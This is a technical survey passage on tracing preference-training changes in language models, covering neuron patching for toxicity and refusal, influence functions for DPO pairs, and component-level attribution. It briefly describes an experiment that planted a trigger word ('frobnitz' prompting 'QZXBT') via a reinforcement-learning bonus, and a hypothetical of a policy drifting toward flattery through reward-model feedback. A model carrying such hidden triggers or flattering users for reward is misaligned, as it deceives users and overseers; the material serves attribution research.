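Patching experiments need controls because a large enough patch will always reproduce the DPO model's behavior, as copying every activation from that model does. A set of neurons is informative only if patching it reproduces the behavior much better than patching a random set of the same size from the same layers.

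### A few layers or many small shifts

Researchers disagree about how concentrated the effects of preference training are. Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO makes a model less toxic by damping a few MLP neurons that promote toxic words. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on four pretrained models, from GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless text, then scored it on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies.

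They trained a probe to find a toxicity direction $\hat{w}$ in the final layer and calculated how much less each neuron wrote along it after training:

$$\Delta_i = \Big(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{DPO}} v_i^{\text{DPO}}\Big)\cdot \hat{w}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream and $m_i$ is its average activation. The team then patched the 256 neurons whose vectors were most aligned with toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, the patch lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465. DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the patch reproduced 24% of the change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patch reproduced 3%.

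The rest of the effect was spread across the MLP layers. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less toxicity and the others wrote more, so the net reduction was the difference between the two. The vectors $v_i$ hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after, so comparing those weights neuron by neuron would have shown almost no difference.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. The figure can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO moved toward toxicity. But in Llama-3.1-8B the groups contain about 240,000 neurons, more than half of all its MLP neurons, and the team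 had picked them because their changes reduced toxicity. The result therefore shows that many small shifts are enough to reproduce the effect, but it doesn't identify any neurons as special. The team also matched DPO's toxicity score without using the DPO model's activations, by shifting 55% of Llama's MLP neurons by 1% each away from toxicity, with some loss on a measure of text quality.

Chen and colleagues found a more concentrated effect in three models of about 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Patching the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance, while patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. On HarmBench, which was not part of the training data, their published scores imply that the patch reproduced 71% to 82% of the change. The training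 method could only rescale activations in the MLP layers, so it could not have changed the attention layers. Even this set of 20,000 neurons is far too large to study one by one.

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) claims that the changes are strongly localised. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the base model, Llama-3.2-1B, one layer at a time, and measured the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses in 80 preference pairs from Anthropic. Patches in the middle layers widened the gap most. Chaudhury then fitted a sparse regression to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each of the 16 layers, and only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient.

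This is weak evidence for a single location. Activations in neighbouring layers are closely related because each layer adds to the same residual stream, and a sparse regression tends to keep one of several related predictors and drop the others. The coefficient is also negative ($-0.18$), so larger changes at layer 8 went with smaller gains. The experiment also doesn't isolate preference training, because it starts from the base model, and the paper attributes the tuned model to supervised fine-tuning in one place and to DPO in another.

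A newer experiment suggests instead that DPO's changes are not confined to a few layers. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the output of each of the 32 attention layers in Llama-3-8B, one at a time, before and after DPO. Each of the 300 test questions came with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, and the desired answer was the one that followed the passage. The team measured each layer's effect on the gap in logits (the raw scores for possible next tokens) between the desired answer and the alternative. DPO changed a layer's effect by 1.00 on average, and eight layers switched from helping to hindering or the reverse. After training, 11 layers still worked against the desired answer on average. The experiment covers only attention layers.

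The studies disagree partly because they measured different units. Thousands of tiny neuron shifts can add up to one consistent direction in the residual stream. Patching a whole layer would then have a large effect, while patching any small set of neurons would have almost none. Chaudhury also found that patching only four principal components of a middle layer reproduced nearly the whole effect, which fits this explanation.

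How much of the change a single direction can explain probably depends on how narrow the preference data is. *MetaSteer* (2026) discusses an approximation in which DPO adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt. The mathematics gives a single direction for one pair, at the token where the two responses first diverge, but other pairs diverge at other tokens and their directions may differ. A dataset about toxicity may come close to one direction, but a mixture as broad as Dolci or the OLMo 2 pairs probably needs many. The best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning makes small shifts across many neurons. This explains the toxicity results in four models, though toxicity is only one narrow behaviour.

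### Choosing a target

An investigator can choose an attention head, a neuron, an SAE feature or a concept direction as the target of a trace. Each has advantages and tends to fail in its own way.

| Target | In its favour | Sign of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | There are few enough to test one by one | Randomly chosen heads work about as well |
| MLP neuron | It is part of the model, so it needs no extra training | Patching it recovers only a small share of the change |
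| SAE feature | It often has a meaning that people can read | The SAE fits one checkpoint much worse than the other |
| Concept direction | It combines many small shifts into one number | Directions from different examples of the trait disagree |

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Researchers understand what some kinds of head do, such as induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Zhang and colleagues tested whether causal measurements can identify useful heads by steering the model at the heads those measurements selected. On Llama-3-8B, steering at the heads selected by ablation led to the desired answer 79% of the time, against 62% to 66% for three random sets. On Qwen2.5-14B, the heads selected by patching reached 73%, which would have looked like a success without the random sets, one of which reached 75%.

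The investigator also has to decide which property of an attention head to measure. For refusal, a head's output is a better target than its attention pattern. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that adding a refusal direction changes a model's output mainly through the information that heads copy, and little through which tokens they attend to. Freezing all the attention patterns reduced performance by only 8.83%.

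SAE features work better for common behaviours than for rare ones. In a test that Zhong and Raghunathan cite, SAEs detected concepts with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.70 when half the examples contained the concept, but only 0.24 when 1% did. An SAE trained on the SFT checkpoint may also make a feature seem to disappear after DPO when training has only rotated it. The investigator should measure reconstruction error on both checkpoints, in the same layer, before concluding that a feature has disappeared.

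A concept direction is the natural choice if the change is spread over many neurons, and it seems fairly robust for refusal. Cheng and colleagues found that different ways of computing the refusal direction work through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. Toxicity is less uniform. When Yang and colleagues replaced their single toxicity direction with three in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons reduced toxicity along one direction and increased it along another. If a trait has several parts, tracing them separately will show whether different preference pairs changed each one.

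Once a target has passed a patching test, the investigator writes it as a number that depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. For a refusal direction $v$ in layer $\ell$, this could be

$$m(\theta) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} v^{\top} h_\ell(x;\theta),$$

where $P$ is the fixed set of harmful prompts and $h_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the layer's activation at the end of prompt $x$. If a weaker refusal direction lies behind the OLMo 2 model's new compliance, $m$ will be lower after DPO than at the SFT checkpoint, and the size of that fall is what the preference pairs have to account for.

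## Scoring preference pairs with influence functions

An influence function can estimate how much each preference pair contributed to the change in $m(\theta)$. The derivation works for any training loss. Most studies so far have used held-out loss as $m$ instead of a component's activation.

### Deriving the score

Let $\ell(z_i,\theta)$ be the loss on training example $z_i$, and suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ examples. Now give one example, $z_j$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to

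$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_j,\theta)\right].$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla\ell\big(z_i,\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell\big(z_j,\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, shows how fast the parameters move. The sum contributes the Hessian $H$ multiplied by that speed, and the extra term contributes the gradient of example $j$:

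$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z_j,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j,\hat\theta).$$

The chain rule turns this movement into a change in $m$:

$$I(z_j, m) = -\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z_j,\hat\theta).$$

Removing the example is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted effect of removal is $-I/n$. Some papers reverse the sign of $I$, so a reader has to check what a positive score means before deleting examples.

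The inverse Hessian accounts for curvature. Suppose an example's gradient has size 1 in each of two directions, and the loss has curvature 10 in one and 0.1 in the other. Upweighting the example moves the parameters at a rate of 0.1 in the steep direction and 10 in the flat one. Without the inverse Hessian, the estimated rates would be equal.

*Simfluence* (2023) shows that an example's influence score matches the effect of training on it once more at the end of the run, with an update that divides the gradient by the curvature. The scores are additive, so they miss interactions between pairs that teach the same thing.

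The derivation requires a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks usually break both conditions, because developers rarely train to convergence and the loss often has flat or negatively curved directions. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. But the damped score no longer estimates exactly the effect of leaving the example out. DPO is particularly far from the ideal case. Bhalla and colleagues made only one pass through Dolci, for example, and the DPO loss on a single pair has no minimum, since it keeps falling as the margin grows.

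### Inserting the DPO loss

Write $h$ for the implicit reward margin of a pair, so that the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $h$ is $-\sigma(-h)$. The reference model stays frozen, so only the model in training contributes to the gradient of $h$. Multiplying the two parts, as *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) does line by line for a model that also reads images, gives

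$$\nabla\ell = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big),$$

where $g_w = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is the gradient for the chosen response and $g_l = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ is the gradient for the rejected one. The influence of the pair is then

$$I = \beta\,\sigma(-h)\;\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\big(g_w - g_l\big).$$

The vector $g_w - g_l$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The score is positive if moving the parameters in that direction raises $m$. When $m$ measures the refusal direction, we would expect the pair about the television critique to score above zero and the one about the mocking poem to score below it. The subtraction also removes much of what the two responses have in common. If both begin with the same twenty words, the gradients for those words are identical and cancel.

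The factor $\sigma(-h)$ is the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the opposite label. It shrinks as the model learns the pair.

| Margin $h$ | Weight of the pair, $\sigma(-h)$ | Weight after swapping the labels, $\sigma(h)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2 means that training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 20, and the weight has fallen to about 0.12. Scores taken only at the final checkpoint therefore understate the influence of pairs that the model learned early. If training visits a pair three times, at margins of 0, 1 and 2, the weights add up to 0.89, but the final score reflects only the last 0.12. An exact inverse Hessian would partly correct this, because the curvature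 of the loss, $\sigma(h)\sigma(-h)$, also falls, from 0.25 at the start to 0.10 at a margin of 2. Damping weakens this correction, and methods that drop the Hessian omit it.

One remedy is to add up scores from several points in training. TracIn, a method from 2020, does this:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i) = \sum_{t:\,z_i\in B_t} \eta_t\,\nabla m(\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_t).$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch of examples at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Each term estimates how much the step on example $i$ lowered $m$. The method needs no Hessian, but in practice it uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step.

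The same table shows why swapping a pair's labels is a stronger intervention than removing the pair. If the model has reached a margin of 2, swapping the labels makes the margin $-2$, which reverses the gradient and makes it about 7.4 times larger. Removal only takes away the pair's gradient weight of 0.12, while a swap also adds a weight of 0.88 in the opposite direction. These two weights add up to 1 at any margin, so a swap changes the total gradient about 8.4 times as much as removal does at a margin of 2, and twice as much at a margin of 0.

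These ratios describe a small step from the trained model, but a team that relabels its data will normally retrain from the SFT checkpoint, where every margin is 0. If the other pairs still train the model towards the original preference, the swapped pair's margin turns negative during the new run and its weight rises towards 0.88. If few other pairs affect that preference, the model learns the reversed label and the weight shrinks as usual. In either case, wrongly swapping a good pair is likely to do more damage than wrongly deleting it.

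### Making the Hessian affordable

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Every practical method either replaces the matrix with a smaller approximation or avoids computing it in full.

Conjugate gradient solves $(H+\lambda I)\,s = \nabla m$ for $s$ iteratively, without writing out the matrix $H$. Each round needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, which ordinary training software can compute. The score of any pair is then $-s^{\top}\nabla\ell$. The investigator solves the equation once for each measured quantity, or once per column of the pair-by-component table, and reuses the result for every pair. The solution's accuracy depends on the damping $\lambda$, the number of rounds and the size of the batches used to estimate each product.

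EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its block of the Hessian with two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 34 million in total. The method ignores interactions between layers and assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently. The "E" refers to a correction that re-estimates the curvature along each main direction, which takes another pass through the data. Anthropic used EK-FAC for its influence estimates on pretrained models. Sindlinger and colleagues use the simpler K-FAC, and in their experience the correction does not clearly improve attribution.

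DataInf starts from the usual approximation of the Hessian as an average of $g_i g_i^{\top}$ over training examples, where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ in one layer. Inverting the average is expensive, but inverting the matrix for a single example has a simple formula. DataInf therefore reverses the order:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)\right)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

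The two sides can differ a lot. With a single parameter, two examples whose squared gradients are 1 and 9, and almost no damping, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.56. The bound on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits LoRA, where each layer has few trainable parameters. Li and colleagues used DataInf on models fine-tuned with all parameters trainable, after converting the weight changes into LoRA form by matrix factorisation. Any part of the weight changes that the factorisation discards cannot affect the scores. They also justify the method on the grounds that the losses are convex. The DPO loss is convex in the margin, but the margin is a complicated function of the network's weights, so the loss need not be convex in the weights.

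LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 to select instruction data, leaves out the Hessian. The developer first trains a LoRA adapter briefly on part of the data, because gradients from an untrained adapter carry little information. The developer then computes a gradient for every training example and uses a random projection to compress it to a few thousand numbers. After doing the same for a few examples of the desired behaviour, the developer ranks the training examples by how closely their compressed gradients align with those of the desired examples. The developer can reuse the stored training gradients for any number of later searches. *ProDS* (2025) adapts this approach by using the gradients of DPO pairs as the target, so that the ranking favours instruction data that pushes the model toward preferred answers.

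*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) estimates that compressing gradients by projecting them to $d$ numbers adds an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ to their cosine similarity, which is 0.09 for 128 numbers and 0.004 for 65,536. Keeping only part of the gradient is worse. An early version of Nautiyal's code stored the gradient for only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered the embeddings of about 43 tokens and none of the tokens under study, so the scores were meaningless.

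Open-source libraries such as Bergson and *dattri-LLM* (2026) have made attribution methods for large models easier to run, but checking whether the results are right is harder. Sindlinger and colleagues tested plain gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact, and how often they did varied with the method and model size. These were pretraining experiments, so the results may differ for preference pairs.

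### Comparing influence with plain gradient similarity

If curvature matters for preference data, full influence functions should find harmful pairs that gradient similarity misses. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) compared the two methods on a reward model. They trained a LoRA adapter for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on about 8,500 pairs of summaries, without the texts being summarized. To compute influence scores, they ran conjugate gradient on the adapter's 1.2 million parameters and averaged over 100 validation pairs. They then removed the worst-scoring pairs and retrained.

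Removing the worst 10% of pairs by influence raised test accuracy by 1.5%. That gain is not statistically significant, since accuracy measured on 1,000 test pairs is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. Removing the worst pairs by gradient similarity did about as well as removing random pairs. Gradient similarity was better at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the best 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the best 30% by influence left it at about 56%.

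In Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's rankings, the two methods agreed strongly about which pairs were worst and hardly at all about which were best. This makes doubtful their suggestion that curvature matters more around harmful examples than helpful ones, because if both methods removed many of the same bad pairs, the difference in accuracy afterwards may well be noise. The result for helpful pairs is stronger, and it favours the method that needs less compute.

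In a larger study, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also rely on gradient similarity, which they call exact influence. They insert the DPO loss into the influence formula and replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, so a pair's score is the dot product between its gradient and the average gradient of the validation pairs. They trained two models of about 1 billion parameters or less with DPO on 5,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, and scored each pair against 3,000 validation pairs. They then sorted the training pairs into three equal groups by score and continued training on each group separately.

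Training on the lowest-scoring group made the models worse at telling chosen from rejected responses. The highest-scoring group helped at first, but then the loss on test pairs rose even as the average margin kept growing. A few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others shrank. Only the middle group improved the models steadily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a validation set is an imperfect guide to human preferences and that pairs that match it too closely encourage overfitting. Their truncated influence function keeps only the pairs in the middle range.

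This rule is for choosing training data. An investigator tracing a harmful change needs the pairs with extreme scores, which are the most likely to have caused it. The result still matters for repairs, because keeping only the pairs that score best against a small set of test prompts could produce a model that does well on those prompts and worse elsewhere.

Even without a Hessian, the scores were expensive. On one H100 GPU, scoring the 5,000 pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took about six hours, plus nearly four more for the validation gradients. At the same speed, the 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs would take about 19 days, for a model one seventh the size of the one that changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two substitutes that need no gradients:

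- the implicit reward margin itself, whose correlation with the influence score was 0.67 on the Llama model;
- the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation pairs, whose correlation was 0.77 on the other model, Qwen3-0.6B.

The positive correlation with the margin probably comes from pairs with negative margins, since a large positive margin makes the gradient small. A negative margin means that the model still favours the rejected response, often because of training on other pairs. Such a pair has a large gradient that opposes the validation gradient.

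Selecting pairs in the middle range of both substitutes took about five minutes, compared with ten hours for the gradient method. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on the selected 64% of the data raised the win rate against the SFT checkpoint from 77.6% to 84.0% on UltraFeedback prompts, with a language model as judge. Training on only the discarded pairs gave 64.3%. The selections also differed between models, with more overlap within a model family than between families. A pair's score therefore depends on the model, and a team should not reuse scores from one model to audit another.

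Neither study shows that an approximate Hessian is worth the extra computation on preference data. Gradient similarity is a reasonable first pass, and a curvature-corrected method can then check the pairs that matter most. Li and colleagues report plausible results from DataInf. They picked pairs from HH-RLHF that looked harmful to a human reader, and most of the scores matched that judgement. But they did not remove the pairs and retrain, and a score that only matches a reader's judgement adds little to reading the pair. Other researchers have used influence scores to look for biased labellers.

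### When a reward model comes between pairs and policy

In the older route, preference pairs train the reward model, and attribution at that stage works much as it does under DPO. The gradient of a pair is

$$-\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla r(x,y_w)-\nabla r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with the difference in reward taking the place of the implicit margin. The trouble starts when the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, begins to train on its own responses. Suppose a few pairs teach the reward model to favour flattery slightly. The policy produces a little more of it, collects higher rewards, and then produces responses that contain still more. Most of the training data on flattery did not exist when somebody labelled the pairs.

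Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, explain why standard influence functions fail under PPO. The derivation assumes a fixed dataset, but each PPO update changes the responses the next round trains on. Sampling a response is also random and has no gradient, so the calculation cannot trace an update's effect from one round to the next. Ignoring this effect could produce errors that compound over the rounds. Li and colleagues stop at the reward model for this reason. Their PPO scores estimate how much each pair affected the reward for a given response, but not how much that reward then changed the policy.

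Hu and colleagues get around the problem by studying one round at a time, within which the policy trains on a fixed set of responses and TracIn applies. They score each response by how well its gradient aligns with a target, which can be the probability of a particular output or an estimate of overall reward. When training a 2.7-billion-parameter model to be less toxic, they dropped the responses with negative scores, about half of each round, and cut total training time to roughly a quarter. The scores were clearly informative, but they apply to sampled responses, not preference pairs. Hu and colleagues also say the method lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation. It cannot predict what the final model would be like without a given response.

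In principle, one could join the two halves for a single round:

$$\frac{dm}{d\epsilon_j} \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial r_i}\,\frac{dr_i}{d\epsilon_j}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$ in that round. The first factor measures how much that reward changed the policy. The second comes from an influence function on the reward model and measures how much pair $j$ changed the reward. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues calculate this sum, and it would still miss any effects that carry over into later rounds.

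*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) extends the single-round approach to reasoning. It scores each rollout (a response sampled during reinforcement learning) against a gradient from human-approved solutions, then drops rollouts with negative scores and gives more weight to those with higher scores. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the improvement was significant in 36 of 45 settings. Randomly dropping half the rollouts did worse. Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained flawed reasoning, such as steps that made no sense. The error bars come from repeated runs of the trained models, so they may understate variation between training runs.

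That variation was large in Nautiyal's experiment, which planted a behaviour with a known cause. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could earn a bonus for writing the nonsense word "QZXBT". A short supervised stage had already linked that word to the prompt "frobnitz". In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect, so the rewarded rollouts were a real cause for an attribution method to find.

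The gradient methods seemed to find it, with a precision of about 0.4 where chance was about 0.09. But ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. GRPO learns only from groups of responses whose rewards differ, and the planted bonus had created those differences. The methods had identified the steps in which the model was learning something, but not which rollouts within them had taught the behaviour. Scores for individual rollouts were no more reliable. In one case, resampling responses from the same trained model turned a positive result into a null one.

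One signal appeared in all three runs, an alignment between the gradient of the trigger tokens alone and a target built from places where the word appeared in the model's responses. A target that put the word at the start of an artificial reply did not work, and in one run it pointed in the wrong direction. Over a whole response, the effect of the few tokens that matter can be hard to detect among hundreds of others.

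The problem with gradient size also applies to DPO. The gradient for a long response is summed over more tokens, and a pair with a low margin gets more weight, so either kind of pair may rank highly for almost any behaviour. An investigator can check for this by ranking the pairs by gradient size alone. If the list is much the same, the influence scores do not show that the pairs affect the behaviour in question.

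### Splitting a score between tokens

An investigator will often want to know which words in a high-scoring pair made the difference. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too, and the influence score splits into one part per token:

$$I_t = \pm\,\beta\,\sigma(-h)\;\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with a plus sign for tokens in the chosen response and a minus sign for those in the rejected one. The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The parts add up exactly to the score of the pair, which makes it tempting to colour each word by its value and read the result as an explanation.

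Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, object that this reading treats tokens as independent. In a refusal that begins "I can't help with that", the word "help" is nearly certain once "I can't" has appeared, so its gradient and score are small even though it is part of the refusal. The score also doesn't predict the effect of changing the word, because that would alter the context of every later token. Under DPO, changing one token also changes the margin $h$, and therefore the weight of all the others.

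Their proposal is to divide the score between SAE features, which overlap less than tokens do. They insert an SAE at a middle layer, treat its feature activations $r$ as the input to the layers above, and calculate influence only for the parameters of those upper layers. Let $G(r)$ be the training example's gradient for these parameters, and let $s = H^{-1}\nabla m$. The influence of feature $k$ is

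$$I_k = -\,r_k\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_k}\Big(s^{\top}G(r)\Big).$$

Inactive features score zero, and an active feature scores highly if a small change in its activation would greatly change how the example's gradient aligns with the measured quantity. Because $s^{\top}G(r)$ is a single number, one backward pass gives the derivatives for all features at once, avoiding the slow process of calculating each one separately. Yu and colleagues report a speed-up of 10 to 20 times. To connect the scores to text, they look at which tokens activate the high-scoring features.

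Tests of the method used multiple-choice questions and two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. In the SAE, 98.7% of feature pairs were nearly uncorrelated, compared with 64.9% for the text embeddings. Removing the 50 to 100 features with the highest influence changed the models' answers much more than removing the features that were most active or most frequent.

This supports the ranking of features but gives little evidence about the training data. Yu and colleagues switched off features in a finished model without removing any training examples, and they did not compare their scores with those of standard attribution methods. Features that are nearly uncorrelated can still interact in later layers, and the method leaves out any learning in the layers below the SAE. They also did not apply the method to preference pairs, where $G(r)$ would depend on the features of both responses.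 A feature in the rejected response could then change the weight on the chosen response through the margin, so even a split by features would not completely separate the two responses.

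## Aiming an influence score at one component

An ordinary influence score estimates how much a training example changed a measured output, by any route through the network. An investigator can aim the score at a single component in two ways, separately or together. Keeping only the gradients for the component's own parameters gives an estimate of how much the example changed the output through those parameters. Replacing the measured output with the component's activity gives an estimate of how much the example changed that activity.

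### Restricting the parameters and replacing the target

Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters of component $k$, such as the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention head. Restricting the score to these parameters gives

$$I_k(z,m) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_k} m^{\top}\,H_k^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\ell(z),$$

where $z$ is the training example and $H_k$ is the block of the Hessian for $\theta_k$ alone. The score estimates how much $m$ would change if extra weight on the example moved this component and nothing else. It also takes less computing, since one attention head in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has only about 2 million parameters.

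One way to aim an influence score at a component is to replace the score's target, a measure of the model's output, with a measure of the component's activity, $m_k$. For example, $m_k$ could be the average projection of a layer's activations onto a refusal direction. Every parameter can still change, so the score includes the effects of earlier layers that feed the component. Later layers contribute nothing, because the component's activity on a fixed text does not depend on them.

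Whether a score targets a component's parameters or its activations can decide whether a trace finds anything. Suppose a preference pair weakens the refusal direction in layer 20 entirely by changing the MLP in layer 10. A score restricted to layer 20's parameters would be zero, while a score aimed at layer 20's activations would detect the change. Preference training often works this way, at least for toxicity, where DPO made small shifts in thousands of neurons across many layers. But a patching test is still needed to show that the activations affect the model's responses.

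For a concept direction, only the replaced target makes sense, because a direction has no parameters of its own. The replaced target is also the only option for an SAE feature, because the feature's encoder and decoder weights belong to a separate network that preference training never updates.

### A table small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, with two parameters each, and $m$ measures some behaviour of the whole model. The push of a preference pair is the negative gradient of its loss, the direction a plain gradient step on that pair would move the parameters.

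| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $m$ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Diagonal of the Hessian | (1, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Push from pair 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Push from pair 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Each score is a sum of terms, each equal to the push times the gradient of $m$, divided by the curvature. For component A, the score is $1\times 2/1 + 1\times 0/2 = 2$ for pair 1 and $1\times 0/1 + 1\times 1/2 = 0.5$ for pair 2.

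| | Score through A | Score through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pair 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Pair 2 lowers the behaviour overall but raises A's part in it. An ordinary influence score would show only the total of −0.5. Deleting pair 2 would weaken component A's part but make the behaviour stronger overall, because it would also remove the larger negative effect through B. Pair 1 scores zero under B even though it moves one of B's parameters, because $m$ does not depend on that parameter.

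Opposing components are common in real models. In the ablation experiments of *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that 283 of 300 test inputs had at least one attention layer that raised the desired answer's lead by more than 0.5 logits and another that lowered it by more than 0.5.

### When scores add up across components

The totals in the table are correct only because the Hessian has no cross terms between A and B. A cross term means that changing a parameter in one component changes the slope of the loss with respect to a parameter in the other. This happens, for example, when two attention heads can do the same job. Once training has strengthened one, strengthening the other reduces the loss by less.

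Now add a cross term of 0.5 between the first parameter of A and the first parameter of B. The relevant part of the Hessian and its inverse are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.33 & -0.67\\ -0.67 & 1.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores for A and B do not change, because each uses only its own block of the Hessian. They still sum to 2 for pair 1 and −0.5 for pair 2. But with the full inverse, the influence of pair 1 is 1.33 and that of pair 2 is −0.17. Adding the component scores therefore overstates the effect of pair 1 by half and that of pair 2 by a factor of three.

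In general, write $p$ for the push of a pair and $p_k$ for its part in component $k$. The equation

$$\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}p = \sum_k \nabla_{\theta_k}m^{\top}H_k^{-1}p_k$$

holds for every possible $m$ and $p$ only if the Hessian is block-diagonal, meaning that all cross terms between components are zero. The components must also cover all the parameters without overlapping.

An investigator could instead calculate the score with the full inverse and then split it between components. The parts would always add up to the total, but they would be harder to interpret. With the cross term of 0.5, pair 1 would score 2.67 through A and −1.33 through B, and the −1.33 would come entirely from the pair's push on A.

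If the investigator instead replaces the target and keeps all the parameters, the scores add up for any Hessian when the behaviour is a sum of component activities, because its gradient is then the sum of their gradients. The direct contributions of attention heads to a logit approximately meet this condition. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, but the model rescales the stream before it calculates the logits.

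Normalised scores also no longer add up. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale each gradient to unit length so that a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate the ranking. Scores rescaled within each component can still rank the pairs in one column of the table, but each column has a different scale.

### Mechanistic Data Attribution

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues restrict the parameters and replace the target at the same time. Their method requires three choices:

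- a monitoring metric $\mu$, which identifies the component and the period of training in which it forms;
- a projection $\pi$, which selects the parameters $\theta_k$ that belong to it;
- a probing function $q$, which measures how well the component does its job on a set of test inputs.

The score of a training example is then

$$I_k(z,q) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_k} q^{\top}\,\hat H_k^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\ell(z),$$

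with EK-FAC approximating the Hessian inside the chosen parameters.

Chen and colleagues suggest settings for four kinds of component.

| Component | Parameters kept | What the probing function measures |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Query and key matrices | Attention to the preceding token in random text |
| Induction head | Query, key, value and output matrices | The head's contribution to the logit of the token it should copy |
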